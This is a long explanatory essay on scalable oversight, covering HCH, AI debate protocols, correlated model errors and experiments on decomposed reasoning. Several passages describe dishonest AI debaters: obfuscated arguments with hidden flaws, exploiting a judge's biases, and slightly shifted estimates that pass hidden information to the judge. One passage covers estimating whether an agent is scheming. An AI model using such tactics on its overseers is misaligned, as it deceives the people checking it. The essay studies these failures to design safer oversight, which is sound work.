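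In a debate, the opponent takes the place of the colleague who speaks up. She hears the whole argument, knows at least as much as the proponent, and has a reason to interrupt. This works for objections to an answer the proponent has already given, but it helps less when a fact that someone happens to know would have suggested a different question.

### Knowing what to ask

People usually have to learn something about a problem before they can divide it well. Harth's examples include someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend. She thinks of several things the friend could use for a hobby, but realises each time that the friend would choose a better one herself. She needs these attempts to see that she should look for things the friend likes but knows less about.

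To estimate how much this matters, Harth compares a copy in HCH, who has an hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. He supposes that each answer to a sub-question increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c of its current level, because people who understand more ask better questions. After t questions, her understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)^t.

Suppose c is 10% and the copy has time for 50 questions in her hour. Her understanding grows by a factor of about 117. The long thinker has to answer her own questions, so each one may help her only a thousandth as much. If she spends a minute on each, she catches up with the copy after about 47,700 questions, or 33 days without sleep, with almost the whole century left. In this model, questions above some level of difficulty can't be understood in an hour, even if every copy below gives perfect answers.

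Harth doubts that it would be enough for the copy to ask for help with this too, by asking "What should I ask next?" A good answer depends on everything she has learned so far, which she would have to write down for whoever answers. He also suspects that finding the best sub-questions is about as hard as solving the original problem. When he is stuck, he usually needs a new way to look at the problem rather than the answer to a sub-question he already has. His posts on factored cognition changed course repeatedly because he had to try answering some of his early questions to discover that they were bad.

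The numbers in this model are illustrative, and the model probably makes HCH look worse than it is, because it treats each copy as starting from nothing when she could inherit a well-organised summary from earlier copies. But people do seem to learn what to ask as they go along, and this is the strongest reason to doubt the stronger version of the hypothesis. Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would not get a group of people, each working for at most half an hour, to solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. Shah did not expect a small group to manage it either, and thought success would require much larger trees, with some of the work of dividing questions automated.

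This objection has much less force against debate, because the proponent already knows the answer. Harth gives the example of an exercise in linear algebra whose wording would be gibberish to most judges. He divides the solution into seven claims, and one of them is that

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾

for a certain number λ. If the opponent attacks this claim, a judge can settle it with school algebra and never has to find out what the exercise was about. Two of the other claims do require some of the field's concepts, so the proponent would have to explain those. Harth guessed that there was about a 60% chance that idealised debate would work.

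### Small errors in long arguments

A good decomposition can still fail if people make mistakes on the pieces. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and a person gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance of getting every step right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If three people judge each step independently and the majority decides, the chance of error per step falls from 1% to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. All 100 steps are then right about 97% of the time. But over a million steps, the majority would still be wrong about 300 times.

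Stricter voting can work on a task with a million steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used separate model calls for each move and collected answers until one was a fixed number of votes ahead of every other. They also discarded badly formatted answers, since these often indicated confused reasoning.

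According to their formula, if each call is right 99% of the time and there is only one plausible wrong answer, a lead of three votes gives about a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. A lead of four raises this to 99%. Their system completed the puzzle with no mistakes, and fairly small models were enough.

This is good evidence that unreliable reasoners can complete a very long argument correctly if someone has already divided it into steps with clear answers. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the division themselves and left open how a system might find one. Their method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one at every step.

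Many questions don't have a single right answer for people to vote for. Christiano suggested that three copies could discuss a problem, each propose an answer, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. This can work only if the copies recognise good answers other than their own. He imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If copies with different good answers cannot agree, voting cannot reduce the 1% chance of a bad result. The discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on the problem.

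Voting also helps less in HCH, because its copies share mistakes. If the 1% of errors all come from steps that mislead the person every time, voting leaves the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error at 37%. If half of the errors are shared and the other half are independent, a majority vote of three copies raises that chance to about 60%, and adding more copies would never raise it above 61%.

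Nobody can measure how often copies of one person would make the same mistake, but researchers have measured how often language models do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models outvoting strong ones may account for part of the gap. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so their mistakes were far from independent.

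It is less clear whether a more varied group would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they were accurate, or if they had the same developer or architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes, but no fixed rule it tested was best both when most judges shared an error and when only a small group did. Copies of one person would probably share even more mistakes than these models do.

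Another approach is to require arguments that can tolerate some mistakes. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers debates in which some fraction ε of human judgements are wrong, and aims for a game that the proponent can win only if her argument would still hold despite that many errors. A proof in which every step is essential would fail this test, while a case for trams that rested on several separate benefits, any two of which were enough, might pass. One reader asked how anyone could choose ε, since many of the questions people would judge have no known correct answers to check their judgements against.

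### Pieces that stay fuzzy

This arithmetic depends on each piece having a right answer that people usually find. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this holds for research on whether AI systems are safe. They consider how researchers might estimate the chance that a new AI agent is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. One sub-question might be how relevant an experiment is if it used a different model, deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts could disagree about this almost as much as about the original question, and a mistake could invalidate any assessment that relied on the experiment.

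They still think decomposition is useful if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. It is unknown whether research questions like this one meet that condition. The condition is less strict than the one in Harth's model, where the judge must be able to verify the final statement with confidence. In that model, a judge who is 80% sure of the statement has not verified it, so the proponent loses. An honest proponent could therefore never win on a question where every piece leaves people about 80% sure.

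If people work with probabilities instead, they need a way to combine them. Combining steps is simple in a proof, because the conclusion is right if every step is right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. They imagine ten research papers that each provide some evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look very unlikely, even though they may all assume the same theory of how such agents behave.

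Suppose that scheming initially seems as likely as not, and that each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by 2^10 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they share is false, and that if it is, the ten results are equally likely whether or not the agent is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times higher, although no individual paper contains a mistake.

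Some shared weaknesses are easy to notice, such as two papers using the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are. They suggest that researchers could rely on only a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine but would require trusting whoever chose the papers. They also suggest that an AI agent could condense a large body of research into a few new results. Researchers would score these results by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them, and people would then have much less to check.

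In Harth's model, this difficulty appears as an implication that nobody can verify. A debater could explain "the agent is probably safe" by citing the ten papers and stating that their results together make scheming unlikely. A judge might be able to verify every result but not that last statement, because it depends on everything the papers have in common. A city deciding on trams could face the same problem. Its forecasts of passengers, fares and house prices might each be reasonable but all assume that the population will keep growing.

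## Can one debate stand in for every argument?

Someone judging the case for trams could in principle work through every argument, every objection to it and every reply. In a debate she follows only one sequence of them, chosen by two AI systems, each trying to win. The debate can be a short cut to her idealised judgement only if the sequence she sees is good evidence of how the other sequences would have turned out.

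Under the basic rules set out by Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, but both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend one it thinks is wrong. The debates are mainly for training. Afterwards the system can answer without a debate, because training has rewarded answers that hold up under criticism.

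### One path through the tree

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell imagine a debate about where someone should go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins.

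The Alaska debater might instead have said that Bali is too hot, and its opponent could have replied that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. It might then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the opponent could have replied that it is January. The judge in the passport debate hears none of these arguments. But a skilled debater would have foreseen the replies and raised the passport because that objection had the best chance of winning. If its best objection fails, the others would probably have failed too.

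Suppose a debate has 20 moves, with two options at each. It can end in 1,048,576 (2^20) different ways, and the judge sees one of them. With 40 moves, there are about 1.1 trillion possible endings, but the judge reads only 20 more statements.

The evidence is only as good as the debaters' foresight. If both overlooked a typhoon warning, the judge would choose Bali and couldn't tell from the transcript that she had missed something. Irving and Askell hope that if the debaters are well matched, such failures will at least not be malicious, since a misleading argument should still lose. But a much stronger debater could win with a falsehood that its opponent couldn't refute, so Irving and colleagues would have the same model play both sides.

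Some of the rules differ from those of ordinary debating. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has admitted that its first answer was not the best. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, since otherwise the debaters would have to cover the whole tree. The judge should not stop when she first feels sure, since she may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. The debate ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, so her view is settled against the objections the debaters can think of, but not necessarily against every objection that exists.

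Many decisions depend on several considerations, and a debate that follows a single line of argument can seem a poor way to weigh them. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise the evidence as a whole and let the opponent challenge any part of it. They think this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

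### Why a short debate can settle an enormous question

Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H to find out how much a debate could decide in theory. H takes a question q and what the debaters have said, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no.

Without any help, H can only answer questions it can work out for itself. If one AI system may show it something, H can also handle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) = 1?" A sudoku puzzle is like this, because a solution is hard to find but easy to check. With a second AI system replying, the question becomes whether there is a move x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1. The choice of a holiday has this form too: there is a destination such that, for every rival the opponent names, the judge prefers the original. Further rounds extend the pattern:

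there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this pattern covers every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues use this textbook theorem to conclude that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer when the debate is played perfectly.

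The theorem relies on repeated halving. A computer with limited memory may run for 2^50 steps, but its complete state at any moment is short enough to write down. Alice claims it finishes in a certain state and says what state it was in halfway through. If her final state is wrong, at least one of the two halves must contain a mistake, and Bob chooses which half to examine. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 50 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In terms of the pattern, there is a midpoint such that, for either half Bob picks, there is a further midpoint, and so on.

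Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she says 97 up to 512 and 76 above it, Bob points to the upper half, which has only 75. After ten halvings a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range of 2^100 numbers, too many to check one by one, the debate would need only 100 halvings.

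The theorem assumes that H makes no mistakes and that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. If the analogy holds at all, it suggests that the judge's limits need not restrict what the debaters can show her.

Halving can fail when an argument depends on chance. Suppose Alice forecasts tram passenger numbers by simulating 1,000 days, and she chooses the random variation in each. She could make every day slightly busier than expected. Bob could not point to a false step because each day would look plausible, even though the run as a whole would be extremely improbable. The theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game. They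 left open how people should debate such forecasts.

A human judge may also fail at the last step. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two systems debate a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. One of them, Alice, claims that a certain lemma contains the first mistake, so she can't keep moving her objection to earlier steps. The debate narrows to one inference, which the judge can check by its logical form even though she doesn't know what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and it should, because a person who checks the form of a sentence she doesn't understand can easily miss that a word has changed meaning.

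People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change her mind. Irving and Askell suggest that there may be a threshold above which a judge who can recognise her biases when someone points them out becomes less biased through debate. Below it, debaters win by exploiting her biases, so debate makes the answers worse. They offer this only as an intuition, much like the threshold in Christiano's universality conjecture.

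### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that arose when people played the game. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. They had fixed several earlier problems with the rules but had no fix for this one.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test and learns that it is not, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. If the number is not prime, it has a factor of at most about 300 digits, so Alice divides that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. To find out, he might have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size. He can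 only guess, and he has to guess again at each of about 1,000 halvings. He will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor, where Alice's claim is true, and lose the debate even though he was right.

In this case the judge could run Bob's quick test herself, but many questions have no such test. Alice does not need to know where the factor is either, so the dishonest debater needs no more insight than the honest one to make an obfuscated argument.

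If the judge let Bob win whenever he said that an argument contained a mistake he couldn't find, a dishonest Bob could defeat every long argument, including the sound ones. She needs some way to tell whether his claim is true.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoid the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by requiring the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. They show that the side with the correct answer then has the higher expected score, even if its computing power is limited. The judge still has to check only a little of the argument, but the debaters have to write all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to follow may become impossibly long when it is rewritten for people to follow. If the length grew with the cube of the original, 1,000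 steps would become a billion. When the long version can't be written out, the debaters have to explore it selectively by breaking the question into parts, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Probabilities in place of accusations

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

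In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob might give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. Alice's claim that neither half contains one then has at most a 50% chance of being true. To defend it, she would have to show that one of his estimates is wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so the difficulty of finding the flaw now counts against her, as the one who made the argument.

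Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, with not much more computation than she uses. A dishonest Alice therefore loses on average. They construct Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself. They compare the game to code review, in which a reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely. The reviewer asks for tests there, and a programmer whose code works can supply them.

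Bob can abuse this power. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them essential, and Bob gives each step a probability of 99%. These are also the right probabilities if exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of the 100, in which case the conclusion is certainly wrong. Alice knows that every step is true, but on any one step she can show only that Bob is off by one percentage point. If the game ignores errors that small, her correct argument loses.

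An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose the conclusion would still follow if only 60 of the 100 claims were true. To cast the same doubt on it, Bob would have to lower his probabilities by dozens of percentage points, and Alice could easily show that he was wrong. She needs only one stable argument for each answer, and training should teach her to look for it.

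An honest argument must be stable to win, but a dishonest one loses on average whether or not it is stable. The protocol therefore fails in the safer direction, by rejecting some truths. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious anyway of an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. The stability requirement does exclude sound proofs in which every step is needed, although in mathematics a computer can sometimes check those.

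The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by how likely each subclaim was given the others. A July 2026 revision instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The three researchers who found and corrected the error became co-authors of the paper.

### What it costs to catch a lie

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), led by two of those researchers, proposes a protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks down her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, in a way that depends on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges a single claim.

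They use the example of an AI system that has written a social science paper and has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the correct published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has at least a 17/66, or 26%, chance of finding a misdescribed paper by picking one of the 66 at random. But if Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it may be as low as 2%.

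The general rule uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is ρ. If he picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If an argument has q steps and all of them are essential, ρ is q.

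Suppose a debate goes through five levels, each claim splits into 99 subclaims, and ρ is at most 4. The full tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom. Bob has at least a 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer in a single debate. If he and Alice repeat the debate about 4,700 times, he has a 99% chance of catching it at least once. This takes far fewer human judgements than checking all 9.5 billion claims, but 4,700 is still a lot for one question.

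Bob only has to understand the argument well enough to see how errors would affect it. He doesn't have to know which subclaim is false, so hiding the error doesn't help Alice. Li and colleagues also improve on prover-estimator debate by making honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and on every question instead of on average.

They prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to reliably tell a true claim from a false one when the sensitivity is ρ at each of d levels. Some classical proof systems avoid such limits by using the inner workings of the computation they check, but doing the same here would require something like the source code of human judgement.

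The protocol does not solve the problem of combining uncertain evidence that may share a flaw. The rule for getting from subclaims to the conclusion, here a majority of papers, is fixed before the debate starts. If the papers all rely on one mistaken theory, random sampling helps only if the person who reads a sampled paper can recognise the mistake.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able AI systems and on at least one of them being truthful. In their alternative, a single AI system proves its answer to a checker, who consults a person only occasionally. This can work if the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small share ε of the human judgements are changed. It can't work for every task, because if the result depends on every one of a million judgements, the checker has to verify all of them. In their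 best protocol for robust tasks, the number of judgements the checker needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, however many the task involves, so it is on the order of 100 if ε is 1%. Instead of debate's assumptions about the two systems, the protocol assumes that the single AI system can't break the cryptography used. The checker also needs the complete procedure for combining the judgements in advance, whereas in debate Alice can work out her argument as she goes.

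### When the judge is wrong

Each of these proofs takes human judgement as the standard of what is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points this out about doubly-efficient debate and the protocols of Chen and colleagues. The same is true of prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol, and in the PSPACE theorem the algorithm H is that standard. Chen and colleagues defend robustness partly on the ground that people make mistakes, but their protocol still guarantees the answer that follows from the human judgements.

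This matters because the judgements at the bottom of the tree are, in practice, whatever the person says after a minute or two with one small claim, rather than her considered views. If she is consistently wrong about some kind of claim, a perfect debate reaches the conclusion that follows from her mistakes, and an honest debater cannot win by correcting them. The theorems therefore relate her judgements on small questions to the answer to a large one, but do not establish how close those judgements are to what she would think on reflection.

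Irving's 2025 model for UK AISI tries to allow for human error by requiring a winning argument to survive a share ε of wrong judgements. Nobody knows which judgements are wrong, so Bob, one of the two debaters, may replace the person's answers with any he likes on up to a share ε of all questions. This rule works if both debaters have unlimited computing power. To keep Bob from changing his choice of questions during the debate, Irving suggests freezing a copy of him at the start and asking it, question by question, whether to reject the person's answer. Sampling questions at random then shows whether the copy rejects too many.

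The share of questions that people judge correctly depends on which questions are counted. The questions people normally face could be very different from those that trained debaters put to a judge. Debaters might learn to steer towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life but that people nearly always get wrong. A person who was right about 99% of ordinary questions could then be wrong about most of the questions that decided debates.

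Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε without known answers to check against, and also worried that Bob might have too much power. Suppose there are a million possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 10,000 answers. If only 500 questions are relevant to trams, he can replace all 500 answers, and Alice can't win however good her case is. Dai's own analogy was a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. Bob could overrule everything the judge knew about that program while leaving the judge's knowledge of almost all other programs unchanged.

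Dai asked how to choose ε. The reply was that researchers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and can then check how often quick judgements differ from these careful ones, which should be closer to idealised judgement. This comparison would miss errors that the experts also make. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. That finds about the highest ε at which the system is still useful, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

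Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that human judgements define the truth. In their model, a claim is true or false regardless of what the person judging it thinks. That person puts a series of checks to one AI system and may make a mistake in any of them. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. After five checks, a false claim survives about 3% of the time and a true one about 77% of the time. After ten, the figures are about 0.1% and 60%. Adding checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. The calculation is useful for tasks like checking a conference timetable, where a random check has a known chance of finding a clash. Nobody knows these probabilities for moral questions, and the model excludes any statement without a definite truth value.

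### Learning what convinces the judge

The results so far are about how debaters would play once they knew the game. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* examines how they would learn it. The debaters start without knowing the judge's standards and face a series of questions. After each debate they learn only the judge's verdict, not whether their answer was right.

A small example in the paper shows how this can go wrong. It has one question with two possible answers, and the first debater can use a strong argument or a weak one. With the strong argument, the judge reaches the right verdict whatever the second debater says, but with the weak one, the judge follows the second debater's reply. If the first debater begins with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and the second debater's reply supports that answer, the judge approves it. Neither debater then learns that anything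 is wrong, and they repeat the mistake for ever. With a random start, this happens a quarter of the time.

If the second debater aims only to limit its worst-case losses, it has little reason to do better, because a perfect opponent would beat it every round anyway. Scoring it against the best it could have done in each round fixes this, since it is no longer penalised for losing to an unanswerable argument. In the example, the pair then make at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But the paper also gives a case where, even with this scoring, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

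Abandoning opposition between debaters on this evidence would be rash. The cooperating debaters share the goal of giving the right answer, but alignment researchers are still trying to ensure that AI systems have that goal. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and rejected the idea because the two could agree on statements that sounded consistent but were false.

Mistaken verdicts do more damage when learning from debates than mistaken labels do in ordinary learning. Suppose the best possible learner would make d mistakes with a reliable judge. If k of the verdicts are wrong, then in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes need not be much larger than k in the long run. Truth here means whatever a perfectly argued debate before an error-free judge would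 establish, so the result covers a judge's occasional slips but not mistaken standards.

### True statements that still mislead

A debate can also reach the right verdict but leave the judge worse informed about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers a debater that wants to win but also has a second aim, such as influencing what the judge believes about another matter. There are usually many winning arguments, so it can choose one that also serves the second aim. Suppose a debater correctly argues for trams, and takes all its examples of bad planning from the current mayor's record. The judge is right about the trams, but she may vote against the mayor because of these examples, without knowing that they were chosen selectively.

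The paper proves this for a version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater has to estimate a long series of probabilities. The judge accepts estimates that are close enough, so the debater can shift each one slightly up or down without losing. One shifted estimate reveals almost nothing, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes having the opponent look for small errors that are persistently in the same direction. This reduces how much hidden information the debater can send, but it requires more checking and does not guarantee that no hidden messages get through.

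The formal result concerns the information in the transcript, not how a person would interpret it. A real judge might miss the pattern completely, or be swayed by it without noticing. Idealised judgement is less exposed to this, because a person who had followed every line of argument would know about the bad plans that had nothing to do with the mayor. In a debate, the judge would learn about those plans only if the opponent brought them up, and the opponent has no reason to do so if they don't affect the verdict on trams.

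## What have experiments found?

No experiment can give a person unlimited thought, so researchers have tested parts of the idealisation separately. Some experiments divide reasoning among many people or many calls to a model. Others give a person more time, or show them arguments they would probably not have thought of. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, which makes them easy to score, but a correct answer can differ from the one a particular person would reach on reflection.

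### Reasoning in pieces

Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole argument. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert who had read the review added quotations that counted against each step. Each participant then saw only one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true.

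Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 of these arguments, with at least four people judging each step, and accepted a claim only if every step passed. People who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

However, Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the results. Under the rule that gave 69%, one very sceptical participant was usually enough to fail a step. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%. Participants disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments this short.

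Many of the mistakes came from combining subclaims. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but none connected the two. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Participants missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing. Under one of the less strict rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases participants had overlooked missing evidence.

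Under the same rule, 12 true claims failed, half of them because the evidence was too indirect for a small argument. A reviewer can spend a paragraph making a film sound good without saying so in any one sentence, so someone who reads only three short quotations from it may miss a point that is clear from the whole paragraph.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on nested arithmetic such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. When GPT-3 had to answer straight away, it got 15% of the simplest expressions right and 1.6% of the most deeply nested ones. When it wrote out the intermediate steps, it got 66% and 17% right. EleutherAI also padded the direct questions with blank spaces, which gave the model a comparable amount of computation but no steps to write. This made its answers slightly worse, so the steps themselves seem to have helped.

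A harder version was closer to HCH. Each function called a simpler function twice, and GPT-3 had to work out which calls it needed, answer them as separate queries and combine the results. With one layer of functions, it was right 22% of the time, compared with 2.8% when it answered directly. With three layers, it was right 0.9% of the time, compared with zero. The sample prompts that EleutherAI published contain mistakes that may have lowered the scores for splitting the problem into queries. One prompt gives f(5) as 5, then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation.

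Worked examples made no real difference to GPT-3's scores on word problems from MathQA, a multiple-choice test. It scored between 21% and 22%, while guessing would have scored 20%. To solve a word problem, the model first has to identify the relationship involved, such as distance equals speed times time, and the worked examples often left out this step.

These results are mostly of historical interest now that models can carry out far longer calculations, such as Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle. The MathQA result is about finding the steps, the other half of factored cognition, which that puzzle did not test.

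Splitting a question into smaller ones may also make the reasoning easier to check, even if it does not make the answer more accurate. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2023, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A person learns very little from checking reasoning that is not faithful.

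The researchers gave an early version of Anthropic's model Claude 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model could reason about this in one continuous passage, or break it into sub-questions about what breed Scooby-Doo is, how big that breed grows and how big a pouch is. In one version of the second method, it answered each sub-question without seeing the original question. The researchers then inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, and separately tried prompts that hinted at an answer.

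| How the model reasoned | Correct answers | Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted | Change in accuracy with a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Sub-questions answered in one passage | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Full division lowered accuracy by about four points, because each sub-question was answered with so little context, but it made the answer depend much more on the reasoning that a person could see. Dividing a question protected the model from hints only when it answered the sub-questions separately, without seeing the hint. This somewhat supports the design of HCH, in which a copy who receives a narrow question need not know what answer the person above her is hoping for.

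### A few more minutes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues studied thinking time more directly in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They wanted AI systems to imitate people's slow, careful judgements, but these take a long time to collect. Checking the facts in one lecture, for example, might take five hours. They hoped that a system could learn to predict slow judgements from a few slow ones and many more quick ones.

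The researchers recruited over 800 volunteers for two tasks. In one, people compared quantities without looking anything up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true. They could search the web and had eight minutes in total. The researchers collected about 26,500 judgements and recorded who made each one and at what stage of their thinking.

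Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were poorly suited to the purpose. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had expected, so a system had little improvement to predict. They also could not easily distinguish real differences between people from noise. Half the participants answered five or fewer questions in each task, which is little evidence of how a person thinks. People's responses did differ between questions, but the algorithms of the time could make little use of this.

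The noise is an especially serious problem for idealised judgement, which has to be a specific person's. A system that can't tell people apart can at best learn what people in general say after a few minutes. That may be enough for estimating a whale's weight, but not for predicting how much someone values loyalty relative to fairness.

An earlier pilot had produced larger differences. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* reports that people favoured the right answer on 59% of the estimation questions after at most five seconds, and on 79% after up to about five minutes. For political statements, the figures were 56% after 20 seconds and 65% after up to nine minutes. But people's confidence about the political statements grew faster than their accuracy, and they tended to do worse with more time under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes.

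People also changed their minds less as time went on. For political statements, 12% of judgements crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the last. Views seem to have been starting to settle, but most participants used much less time than they were allowed, so some had probably just stopped thinking.

*Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's web page for the project, explains how the work relates to HCH. The first stage of training a system to imitate the HCH tree is much like predicting one person's slow judgement, so the difficulties that Evans and colleagues met arise before the tree grows beyond one person.

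### Arguments from both sides

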